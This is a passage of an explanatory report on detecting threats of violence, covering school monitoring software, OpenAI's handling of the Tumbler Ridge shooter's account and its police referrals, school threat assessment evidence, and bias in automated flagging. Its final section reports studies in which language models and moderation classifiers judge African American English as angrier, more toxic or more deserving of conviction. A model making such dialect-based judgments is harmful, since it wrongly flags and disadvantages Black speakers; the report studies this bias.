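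The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. About a third of the alerts therefore deserved some attention, far better than the 1 in 24 in the earlier example of screening reported people. But the Lawrence figure covers every kind of concern, and most of the useful alerts may have been unrelated to violence.

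A school's response to an alert can matter more than how often alerts are wrong. The Associated Press also described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke as a chance to teach her.

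In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts from school monitoring software over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalizations. Some of the hospitalized pupils may have been close to suicide, but the count doesn't show how many benefited. RAND researchers reviewed this kind of software in 2023 and found little independent evidence about its accuracy or its effect on suicide.

### Software that scans public posts

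Social Sentinel searched public social media posts for threats connected with the schools and colleges that paid for it. A *Dallas Morning News* investigation in 2022 found that some colleges had used it to monitor student protests. The security company Navigate360 owns the software and sells its successor as Detect.

Navigate360's Detect searches for patterns of words, which the company calls syntaxes, instead of single keywords. A syntax specifies the order of words, how close together they have to be, and which other words rule out a match. For example, a syntax might match "shoot" near "gun" but not near "hoops". The tense of a verb can indicate whether the writer means a future attack or a past event. Navigate360 says it has 1,800 syntaxes, which can match more than 1.5 billion combinations of words.

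It also claims that its models cut the number of posts a school has to read by a factor of 3,000. Even if correct, that figure does not measure accuracy, because discarding 2,999 of every 3,000 posts at random would achieve the same reduction. A buyer would need to know how many of the discarded posts were real warnings, and someone would have to read a random sample of them to find out.

Navigate360 agrees that people must review the results, because only the school is likely to know whether a pupil who writes about "bombing" an election expects to lose it. The invented post about the third floor might not match any syntax, and a teacher saw it only because a pupil was worried enough to send it.

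### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI faces a similar sorting problem with private conversations. In June 2025 its systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, by then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school and killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 11 to 13 before killing herself (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)). Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

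Under OpenAI's referral rule before the attack, human moderators read conversations that software had flagged because a user seemed to intend harm to others. If the moderators found an imminent threat, OpenAI might contact the police (CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's artificial intelligence minister 16 days after the shooting. She wrote that a human review had followed the automated flag, and that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in the account.

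The requirement that a threat be imminent may have excluded this case even if the reviewers applied it correctly, because the attack was still eight months away. Nearly all of the 15 deadliest American mass shooters in the study by Lankford and colleagues had planned for more than six months. A test of imminence suits a police dispatcher deciding where to send a car tonight, but it suits prevention less well, since a counsellor or a relative can do more with eight months than with eight hours. OpenAI's main choices, however, were to ban the user or call the police.

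A ban on its own may achieve little. It lets the user know that somebody has noticed, but it doesn't alert anyone who could help or intervene. The company can also lose track of what the person does next. O’Leary acknowledged that the attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it had a system for detecting banned users who returned.

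### A threshold that had already changed

OpenAI now uses looser criteria for referrals. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and that reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She said that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary dated the work with experts on these criteria to "several months" before her letter, which came little more than two weeks after the attack. OpenAI had therefore probably begun revising its rule before the attack. If it had reviewed earlier bans under the revised criteria, it might have found the attacker's account in time. O'Leary did not mention any such review. A company that improves its criteria has good reason to apply them to recent bans for violent content.

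OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the current process. Software, including classifiers and reasoning models, flags accounts, and trained staff read each flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. In the most serious cases, investigators use structured criteria to assess the overall risk, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

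As described, this resembles structured professional judgement, with software doing the triage and people making the decision. But OpenAI has not listed the criteria, so outsiders cannot compare them with the warning behaviours that research supports. The rule also still includes the word "imminent", whose effect depends on how reviewers interpret it.

The number of reviewers may matter as much as the wording of the threshold. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with disturbing material among millions of messages. If this account is accurate, a looser threshold would lengthen the queue unless OpenAI also hired more reviewers, and an urgent conversation might wait longer to be read.

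### What staff advised, and what the courts may learn

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge give a different account of June 2025. According to Tech Times UK, British Columbia's complaint relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting and whistleblowers to allege that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that company leaders did not act. Families who sued in September also allege that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. OpenAI denies their claims (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

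The two accounts imply different remedies. If reviewers and managers agreed that the conversations fell short of the threshold, the threshold was the problem, and OpenAI may have fixed it. If reviewers saw a credible danger and managers overruled them to protect the company's image, new criteria would not prevent the same thing from happening again. OpenAI would have to change who makes the final decision, and perhaps record each time a manager rejects a reviewer's advice.

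Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts 38 cases against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge attack in the federal court for northern California. Families filed seven in April and 30 on 2 September, and the province and the local school board filed theirs on 21 September. The province wants OpenAI to cover the public costs of the attack, including policing, health care and a replacement school, but has not named a sum. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

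The lawsuit's first claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. No court has yet decided whether an AI company has a duty to do so. Sharma stresses that every claim about what staff concluded and who overruled them is still an allegation. By late September, OpenAI had not responded to the substance of any of the cases. It argues that they should be heard in British Columbia.

Until recently, outsiders could not examine the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). In a ruling reported on 6 December 2026, a US federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the records secret and ordered their release with most redactions removed. The News International reports that a central issue for the judge was how ChatGPT had responded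 to a user who said she was a minor with mental health difficulties.

People who read the records will already know what happened, so almost any violent remark will look like an obvious warning. A fairer test would remove identifying details and mix the conversations with several hundred others that OpenAI flagged in the same month. Experienced threat assessors who did not know which was which could say whom they would have referred. If most of them picked the Tumbler Ridge account and only a few others, OpenAI's decision would look like a clear error. If they also picked half of the rest, the case was much harder than it appears now.

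### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. The company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not break the total down by country, type of threat or outcome (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots.

In one case, Brazilian police accused a 36-year-old farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable, because an alarming sentence may be part of a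 story or an answer to a question.

The Korean news article *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a case in Florida in which a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often visited and described waiting for her in a car park with a gun. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with an electronic tag for the first two.

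His messages contained a target, a means and a date, so even a strict reading of the old rule would probably have covered them. He had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none. A conversation can make a person seem closer to an attack than he is, and the only way to find out is to check. A police visit was justified whether or not he would have carried out the attack.

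Neither case is evidence about the accounts that OpenAI reviewed and did not refer, which is the group the Tumbler Ridge attacker belonged to.

### Private chats and public posts

Research on public posts may not apply to conversations with a chatbot. A person who posts a threat has an audience and may want to frighten, impress or amuse it. A ChatGPT user may be less inclined to perform and more candid about a plan. They may also be writing a crime novel, asking about the news or describing feelings they would never act on. None of the comparisons of violent and non-violent posters used chatbot conversations, so nobody knows how much more common any sign is in future attackers' chats than in other people's.

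Many harmless users probably have violent thoughts. If 50 million American adults used a chatbot and resembled the people in the University of Michigan survey, 1.65 million of them would have seriously thought about shooting someone in the past year. If only one in 100 of those mentioned it to the chatbot, reviewers would have 16,500 people to consider.

Friends, classmates and relatives can also read a public post and report it, and they often know whether the author has a gun or has just lost a job. A private chat may have no human reader except the company's staff, so if they don't report a threat, there may be no one else who can. The staff have never met the user and know less than a friend who reports a post, so the police or a school may have to supply the missing facts.

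Futurism reported that people reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed that it might pass conversations to the police. It noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had argued that conversations with ChatGPT deserve privacy similar to that of conversations with a therapist or lawyer. Users who fear a police visit, including some who would have accepted help, may stop mentioning violent thoughts. If enough users did so, lowering the threshold for police referral could leave the company with fewer warnings to read.

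### Silence and over-reporting

When a company fails to report a real attacker, the victims are harmed, and the company may have to pay damages if they sue. When it reports a harmless user, most of the burden falls on the user and the police. Before Tumbler Ridge, a company had some reason to avoid referrals, which take staff time and upset customers. With 38 lawsuits pending, it now has a reason to refer doubtful cases to protect itself. Neither incentive reliably leads companies to set the referral threshold where it would do the most good.

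Police capacity is unlikely to be a serious obstacle at the present volume of referrals. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. If it has 500 million, 200 referrals a quarter is one for every 2.5 million users. The table shows the police work at lower thresholds, assuming that each referral takes ten hours and a full-time officer works 500 hours a quarter.

| Share of users referred each quarter | Referrals | Police hours | Full-time officers |
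|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.5 million (about the current rate) | 200 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 5,000,000 | 10,000 |

If OpenAI referred 25 times as many people, police forces worldwide would need only about 100 officers to handle the referrals. If it referred one user in 1,000, they would need 10,000 officers for that company's alerts alone, and an urgent referral could be lost among the rest, as the Parkland call was. A small police post in a remote town might struggle at a much lower referral rate than these averages suggest.

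Each time a warning passes from one organization to another, someone can misread it or leave it in a queue. In the Brazilian case, the warning went from OpenAI to the FBI, then to a ministry and on to local police. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police, which should remove at least one transfer in Canada.

A referral does not have to lead to an arrest, and a doubtful case may justify only a conversation. But a company cannot control what the police do with its report. Companies could refer more people with less harm if they could send less urgent cases to a mental health service or a threat assessment team instead of the police. For a pupil, that might be the school's own team, though the company would have to know which school the pupil attends.

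Contacting the police does not guarantee safety either, as Matti Saari's case in Finland showed. A referral from OpenAI in June 2025 would have given Canadian police a chance to prevent the Tumbler Ridge attack, but its likelihood of success depends on what the police would have found and done.

### What companies would need to publish

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has no count of violence referrals, but it lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. That is roughly 300 times the recent rate of violence referrals. Software can match known abuse images automatically, while a reviewer has to interpret a threat, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI neglects violence.

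It does list government requests, including 28 emergency requests for user data in that half-year. OpenAI received ten in the previous six months and disclosed data in response to one of them (OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*).

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months. According to Rijo, it has not committed to any particular figures. To judge its threshold, outsiders would need at least these:

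| Figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Users scanned, accounts flagged, accounts a person read, cases escalated, users banned and users referred | Where most cases drop out |
| Time from flag to human review, and from review to referral | Whether warnings arrive while they are still useful |
| What police found after each referral, such as a weapon, a plan or a joke | How often referrals are justified |
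| Cases in which managers overruled reviewers | Whether the written threshold decides the outcome |
| Arrests, detentions and hospitalizations of people who turned out to be harmless | The cost of over-reporting |
| Known attackers who had accounts, and how far each account got through the process | How often the company misses an attacker |

Police would have to supply some of this, because a company may never hear what happened after a referral.

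To judge whether its threshold for referral is too high, a company needs to know how many of the people its reviewers almost referred had a serious plan. The average success rate of the referrals it made does not show this. Suppose police found a serious plan in 40 of 200 referrals, or one in five, but only four of the next 200 people, whom reviewers almost referred, had one. The rate in that second group would be one in 50, so referring them would be worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct referral were more than 49 times the harm of a false one. That may well be true if a referral leads to a quiet visit, but it is much more doubtful if it leads to 54 days in custody.

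The hardest part is finding out what happened to people below the threshold for referral. Giving the police the names of everyone a company had banned but not referred would itself be a form of mass reporting. An independent research body could instead match the accounts to court and death records without passing any names to the police. The rarity of serious attacks would still limit what it could learn. If it followed 20,000 banned users for a year and found no serious attack, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700.

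## What happens when trained teams assess a threat

When a tip, alert or referral brings a case to the attention of an American school, a team of staff usually assesses it. According to the Learning Policy Institute's *Keeping Schools Safe*, 85% of schools had a threat assessment team in April 2024. Researchers have studied the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG) far more than any other procedure. Cornell (2020), in *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)*, traces it to work at the University of Virginia in 2001. Florida's schools used this model.

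### The five steps

Teams work through a set of papers, School Threat Assessment Consultants' *Forms for the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines*, which divide a case into five steps:

1. The team gets an exact account of the threat, usually by interviewing the person who made it, the intended victim and any witnesses. If nobody expressed an intent to harm, the case ends as "not a threat".
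2. The team tries to resolve the threat as transient, meaning that it was a joke, a figure of speech or a burst of anger with no lasting intent behind it. An explanation, a retraction or an apology can settle this.
3. If that fails, the team treats the threat as substantive. It protects and warns the possible victims, looks for a way to end the conflict, and disciplines the pupil where appropriate. A threat to hit or fight counts as serious, and a threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon counts as very serious.
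4. For a very serious threat, the team also screens the pupil for mental health needs, asks the police to look for planning and preparation, and writes a safety plan.
5. The team carries out the plan, stays in contact with the pupil and changes whatever isn't working.

The University of Virginia's *The Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines* calls the first two steps of a threat assessment "triage". About 80% of cases go no further, 15% turn out to be serious and 5% very serious. When the intent is unclear, teams treat the threat as substantive and take more precautions.

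The forms list 18 observations to help with the decision, such as whether the pupil has a specific plan or can get a gun. School Threat Assessment Consultants tell teams not to add them up. They also say the classification describes the team's process, not the pupil, so a very serious case keeps that label after the team resolves it. This process is not meant for emergencies. If a pupil is on the way to school with a gun, the school should call the police at once.

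### One post, two endings

Consider again the invented post from the start: "Laughed at again. Friday the whole third floor learns my name." Suppose a classmate tells the school that the account belongs to Theo, who is 15. An assistant principal and a counsellor talk to him that afternoon. They ask what he meant, how he thinks others felt when they read it, and what he is going to do now.

In the first version, a substitute teacher mispronounced Theo's long surname that morning for the third time, and the class laughed. He has printed 60 cards showing how to pronounce it and plans to tape them to the third-floor lockers on Friday. He admits he made the post sound sinister because he thought that was funny. The counsellor separately interviews a friend, who has the cards in her bag. Theo deletes the post and apologises to the classmates it frightened. The team records the threat as transient,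 and someone speaks to the substitute teacher. The school keeps the few pages of notes in case Theo makes another threat.

In the second version, Theo also says he was joking, but he can't explain the joke and is still angry. His friend is reluctant to talk, but eventually says that some boys pushed Theo over in a third-floor corridor and that a pupil called Kyle filmed it. She also says Theo told her to stay at home on Friday because he was going to shoot Kyle, so the team now knows of a threat to kill.

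An adult stays with Theo while the principal phones both families and the police. Theo's mother says his stepfather keeps a pistol in a locked box. She agrees to a search, and officers find the pistol in Theo's wardrobe with a sketch of the corridor. A psychologist asks Theo about his sleep, his mood and whether he has thought of suicide, and he says he had not expected to be alive on Saturday.

Under the plan, the stepfather moves the gun out of the house for good. A psychiatrist sees Theo urgently, and a counsellor meets him twice a week after he returns to school. The assistant principal deals with the boys who pushed him and gets the video taken down. The team reviews the plan after two weeks, and the police decide separately about charges.

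| Fact | First version | Second version | Where the team learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and place | Friday, third floor | The same | The post |
| Humiliation | Somebody laughed at him | The same | The post |
| Author | Theo | Theo | A classmate |
| Cause | A mangled surname | An assault and a video | Theo and his friend |
| Plan for Friday | Name cards on lockers | A shooting | Theo in the first version, his friend in the second |
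| Target | None | Kyle | His friend |
| Weapon | No sign of one | A pistol in his wardrobe | His mother and a police search |
| Suicidal thoughts | No sign of any | Yes | Theo |

Software that read only the post would have given both versions the same score. The post was still useful, because without it nobody would have talked to Theo before Friday. Other posts may also help later. The forms suggest asking a pupil which platforms and account names they use and whether they have posted anything else related to the threat, so that the pupil can explain it.

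Even in the second version, the psychologist would not report that Theo is dangerous. School Threat Assessment Consultants advise against definitive statements that a child is or is not dangerous, because such statements "go beyond current knowledge". The report would describe what worries the team and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

### The randomised trial

In a randomised trial published in 2012, Cornell, Allen and Fan assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to serve as controls, then compared what happened to 201 pupils who had made threats. The control schools used a zero-tolerance approach, which relies on removing pupils who make threats.

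In schools that used the guidelines, a pupil's odds of receiving counselling were about four times as high as in control schools, and the odds of a meeting with the parents were about two and a half times as high. The University of Virginia's *VA Student Threat Assessment Guidelines Research* reports that control pupils were almost three times as likely to be suspended for more than ten days, and seven times as likely to be removed from their school.

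Those multiples appear to be odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in how often something happens when it is common. The trial's odds ratio for long suspensions was 0.35. If half of the control pupils had received a long suspension, that ratio would mean 26% of pupils in the other schools did, which is about half the control rate rather than a third. That is still a large effect, but some of it could reflect reporting, since staff trained to look for threats may record milder ones that nobody would have punished severely.

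The trial tested how schools respond to threats, but it was far too small to test whether they prevent serious violence. At the Florida rate of serious injury, a group of 201 pupils would have one such injury about half the time.

### Evaluations since the trial

Later studies are larger but mostly lack random assignment. The National Institute of Justice describes a statewide evaluation in Virginia that matched 260 schools using CSTAG with 267 using a more general form of threat assessment. The Learning Policy Institute reports that CSTAG schools had fewer suspensions, expulsions and police actions than schools with a general approach, and that their pupils described less bullying and fairer discipline. Schools that followed the model most closely had the largest drops in long suspensions. These schools may also be well run in other ways, so the model may not be the only cause.

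Researchers at the University of Virginia, where the model began, carried out most of these studies. Daviess cites a less favourable result from outside that group. In a 2025 survey of 121 Californian high schools, greater use of threat assessment did not reduce suspensions. The schools did not necessarily use CSTAG, so the survey is better evidence about threat assessment as schools commonly practise it than about the model. That practice can be poor, as in Texas, where a *Texas Observer* investigation cited by the Learning Policy Institute found that only 31% of districts had trained team members.

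The most detailed recent data on what follows an assessment come from Florida. In *How do schools support students after a behavioral threat assessment?*, Maeng, Cowley and colleagues (2026) studied 23,134 pupils assessed there in 2021–22. About three-quarters received at least one service. The most common was a consultation with the parents (45%), and a third of the pupils received mental health services. Daviess adds that 26% of assessed pupils in Florida received an out-of-school suspension, compared with 43% in an earlier study in Virginia, and that police took action in fewer than 2% of cases in two large studies.

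Assessment does not seem to harm pupils' schooling. Maeng, Winter and colleagues (2025), in *How prevalent are adverse academic outcomes following a school threat assessment?*, followed 2,287 pupils in 202 Florida high schools. These pupils had lower failure rates in state tests than pupils in general, and a similar dropout rate. Daviess makes the dropout result sound better by giving rates of 0.8% for the assessed pupils and 3.2% for pupils in general, but these are about the same if the first covers one year and the second all four years of high school.

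The newest multistate study, *Violence following a threat assessment*, also looked at physical security. Police officers, guards and anonymous reporting systems in schools had no significant association with attacks or injuries after an assessment, but the team's classification of the threat did. According to the published summary, the odds of an attack were about 20 times higher for serious threats than for others. Daviess quotes rates from the same study of 29% for very serious threats, 22% for serious ones and 8% for transient ones. These rates imply that the odds for serious and very serious threats were only three to five times as high as for transient ones. The larger figure may compare serious threats with cases in which the team found no threat.

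About 8% of transient threats led to an attempt at violence, usually with little or no injury, so even after an apology, a team should check on the pupil again a week or two later.

### How far assessors agree

The procedure is less useful than these results suggest if a threat's classification depends on who is on the team. *Distinction between transient and substantive student threats* tested this with 844 cases from 339 Virginia schools. Researchers who didn't know the pupils classified 148 threats from written accounts. They agreed with the school 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

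This is only moderate agreement. The researchers classified about 44 of the 148 threats differently from the school. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the researchers had only a written summary, while school staff had met the pupil. A reader could easily confuse Theo's two cases if the summary left out what his friend said.

In the same study, pupils were 36 times as likely to try to carry out substantive threats as transient ones. They attempted only 2.5% of the 844 threats, or about 21, so reclassifying a few of those would change that ratio greatly.

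People who assess suspected extremists also sometimes disagree. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a review from December 2025, found that researchers using such tools usually agreed well, with agreement scores from 0.76 to 0.95. Practitioners agreed less in one of the two studies that tested them. For the ERG22+, a British guide to assessing extremist offenders, two experienced researchers reached 0.93 over 50 cases, but 33 trained practitioners reached only 0.47 on one case and 0.59 on another. In the other study, eight practitioners using a German screening tool for jihadist extremism reached 0.80.

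Training helps assessors agree, but some questions remain hard to answer consistently. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool*, Duits and Kempes (2023) gave trained researchers extensive court files on 30 convicted terrorists in the Netherlands. The researchers' agreement was good to excellent on average but low for six of the tool's indicators. A social media profile contains much less information than a court file, so assessors are likely to agree less about a stranger's posts.

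### Whether the TRAP-18 picks out attackers

The TRAP-18, the guide that researchers also gave to GPT-4o, is the best-studied tool for assessing possible lone-actor terrorists. The 2025 review combined four studies of 238 people in total, some of whom had carried out extremist violence. Each study counted how many of the tool's 18 indicators each person showed. The pooled correlation between that count and violence was 0.62, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.87, better than the 0.74 the review gives for the VRAG, the formula for violent offenders.

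The four results differ too much for their average to mean much. In the weakest study, the difference between attackers and others corresponds to an AUC of about 0.62. The strongest study had a perfect AUC of 1, but only two of its 44 people had been violent. Leaving that study out lowers the pooled correlation to 0.53.

No study has scored a group of people with the TRAP-18 and then waited to see who attacked. In every study the researchers knew the outcome or could have known it, so hindsight may have raised the attackers' scores. Nearly all the studies also relied on public sources. One group of raters using such sources could not score half of the indicators in an average case. Journalists write far more about attackers than about other people, which gives raters more to find. Meloy, who owns the tool, is an author of most of the studies.

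The tool's publisher, MHS, says in *TRAP-18* that nobody should count the indicators to determine a level of risk, because that judgement belongs to the assessor. But the studies behind the 0.62 did count them, and the review found no study that tested whether assessors' own judgements of low, moderate or high risk matched what people later did.

Almond and colleagues summarise three comparisons of terrorist attackers with other people of concern. Three warning behaviours were linked with violence in every comparison: planning, identification with earlier attackers and last-resort behaviour. The results for novel aggression and energy burst were inconsistent. In their own survey of people who had made threats, violent people reported an average of 5.3 of the eight warning behaviours and non-violent people 2.1.

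Assessors may need to interpret leakage and threats differently in teenagers than in adults. The *TRAP 18 and Young People Final Report* (2026) suggests that young people who are still working out who they are may have a stronger need for recognition, which makes them "noisier", so they leak more and make more direct threats. If harmless teenagers are noisier too, leakage will distinguish attackers less well among teenagers than among adults.

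### Options for adults

A team assessing a 40-year-old man it doesn't know has fewer options than a school, which sees its pupils every weekday and can call their parents. The team can encourage him to accept treatment, ask a relative or an officer to keep in touch and watch for changes such as a lost job, or help with the dispute behind the threat. Most of this depends on his cooperation. Compulsory hospital care is seldom available because most mass shooters do not meet the criteria for it (UC Davis Health, 2022), and without it, the firearm ban that can follow such a hospital stay doesn't apply.

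Extreme risk protection orders, or "red flag" orders, fill part of this gap. Under these orders, a civil court temporarily bars a person at imminent risk of harming themselves or others from buying or possessing guns. *Extreme risk protection order use in six US states* (Barnard, Betz and colleagues, 2025) counts 21 states that allow them, along with Washington, DC, and the US Virgin Islands. *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, by the gun control campaign group Everytown, counts at least 84,003 uses between 1999 and 2025, almost all after the Parkland shooting. That total includes some petitions that courts refused.

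The best evidence on mass-shooting threats comes from Zeoli, Frattaroli and colleagues (2022), in *Extreme risk protection orders in response to threats of multiple victim/mass shooting*. Of 6,787 cases in six states, 662 (10%) involved a threat to kill at least three people. Courts and police are therefore using extreme risk protection orders to respond to such threats. Zeoli and colleagues say they cannot know how many of the 662 cases would have ended in a shooting, so the study does not show how many shootings the orders prevented.

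A smaller study in California followed people for longer. *California's 'red flag' law utilized for 58 threatened mass shootings* (2022) covers the first three years of the state's law, starting in 2016. The 58 threats made up about 30% of the cases studied, and none of the people who made them went on to commit a mass shooting, lead author Veronica Pear told McClatchy News in an article carried by Mahoning Matters.

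That is encouraging but weak evidence, because 58 people are too few to show whether the orders prevented attacks. If each person had a 1 in 50 chance of attacking without an order, there would be a 31% chance of no attacks even without the orders. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, that figure would be about 94%. Reason's *Red Flag Laws* notes that RAND's review of gun policy research had found no qualifying studies of the orders' effect on mass shootings.

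Still, a judge does not need a precise probability to decide that a man who has threatened to shoot his coworkers should not have a rifle for now. The order temporarily removes the means of attack. It is easier to justify than detention on the same evidence, though someone who has done nothing wrong can still lose the use of his property while it lasts.

### Why a quiet outcome proves so little

No trial has shown that threat assessment reduces killings, and none is likely to. If 1 in 100,000 assessed pupils would otherwise kill someone, and good teams prevent half of these killings, a trial would need about 4.7 million pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Florida would take four centuries to assess that many at its 2021–22 rate.

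The paradox Meloy described applies to single cases. If Theo finishes school without hurting anyone, nobody will know whether the plan saved Kyle's life or Theo would have lost his nerve on Thursday night anyway.

Practitioners reply that they aim to reduce the risk, not to predict who will attack. A 15-year-old with a stolen pistol and thoughts of suicide needs help whether or not he would have fired it. This is a good answer when the intervention benefits the pupil anyway, as counselling or an end to bullying does. It is much weaker for a long suspension or an arrest, which is justified mainly by the violence it is supposed to prevent.

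Researchers could also study outcomes that are more common than killing. A trial would need about 17,000 pupils in each group to detect a halving of serious injuries from 27 in 10,000 cases, and somewhat more because pupils at the same school are alike in some ways. A few large states could manage that in a year or two. Since 45 states now have a policy on threat assessment, the trial would probably have to compare two ways of running a team, rather than having a team with having none.

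The most persuasive of these outcomes are close to the violence itself, and somebody outside the team can check them:

- fights and attempted attacks after the assessment, which both groups of schools record in the same way
- guns that a family or the police have actually removed from a pupil's reach
- counselling sessions that took place, as opposed to referrals
- plans that the team was still following two months later

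Changes in what staff believe or feel are much less convincing evidence. The Learning Policy Institute reports that short CSTAG courses improve participants' survey scores, but that is far from evidence that they prevent attacks. *Protecting Educators* describes a German threat assessment programme in 98 schools that made the specially trained crisis teams, but not other staff, feel safer. Neither result shows whether the teams handled real threats any better.

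Follow-up deserves particular attention because known failures have involved it. The Colorado team that rated a future killer as a low-level risk had not considered all the available information. It wrote a safety plan, but Daviess reports that the plan lacked sufficient follow-up. At Parkland, warnings about the attacker went mainly to the administrator who led the school's threat assessment team. Greene-Colozzi and colleagues found that he lacked the training to assess them or to pass them on to the police and mental health services.

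## Who is wrongly flagged

The decision to look more closely at a person comes before any assessment or follow-up, and it is wrong more often for some groups than for others. Software can misread the way a group writes. Police records can depend more on whom officers catch than on who is violent. Schools and police also watch some people more closely, so they find more to worry about.

### Software that misreads a dialect

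Most of the evidence on language concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans use and that has its own consistent grammar. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets labelled by paid online workers. Among tweets the workers had not labelled offensive, the classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English more typical of white users.

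The classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for African American English (94.3% versus 87.5%). Together these figures imply that the workers had labelled at least 87% of the tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier could achieve high accuracy by flagging nearly all of them. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the software worked better for Black users.

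The bias came partly from the labels. When Sap and colleagues told a new group of workers which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the bias in classifiers trained on each of five collections of tweets.

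Language models show a less visible form of the same bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American or standard English without mentioning race. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime based only on one text by the defendant. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Training on human feedback improved what models wrote about Black people when race was mentioned, but had no clear effect on the prejudice triggered by dialect.

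Newer models still have the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models judged 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration, each in two versions with the same content, one of them in African American English. All 19 models called the African American English version angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, though the difference was statistically significant in only nine. Eighteen called it toxic more often, by an average of 9 points. A typically Black name had a much smaller effect, raising ratings of aggression by about 1 point.

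Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may not resemble real posts. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) used real tweets from Los Angeles. Black speakers of the dialect judged whether the tweets rich in its features expressed anger. GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in those tweets as in the others. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected it in 60% of them, compared with 25% of the others. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, only one or two people labelled each of the dialect tweets, and the two sets differed in content as well as dialect. But Törnberg held content constant and found a gap in the same direction, so content is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

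Explaining the dialect to a model does not reliably help. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs, some of them used affectionately or with pride by the people they normally insult. The systems agreed poorly with readers from those communities, and mostly worse than chance on the word reclaimed by Black Americans. WildGuard, which was designed to check requests to chatbots, flagged every affectionate use. Adding definitions to the instructions improved some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma improved because it scored everything lower, including real insults, so it would also have missed more abuse.

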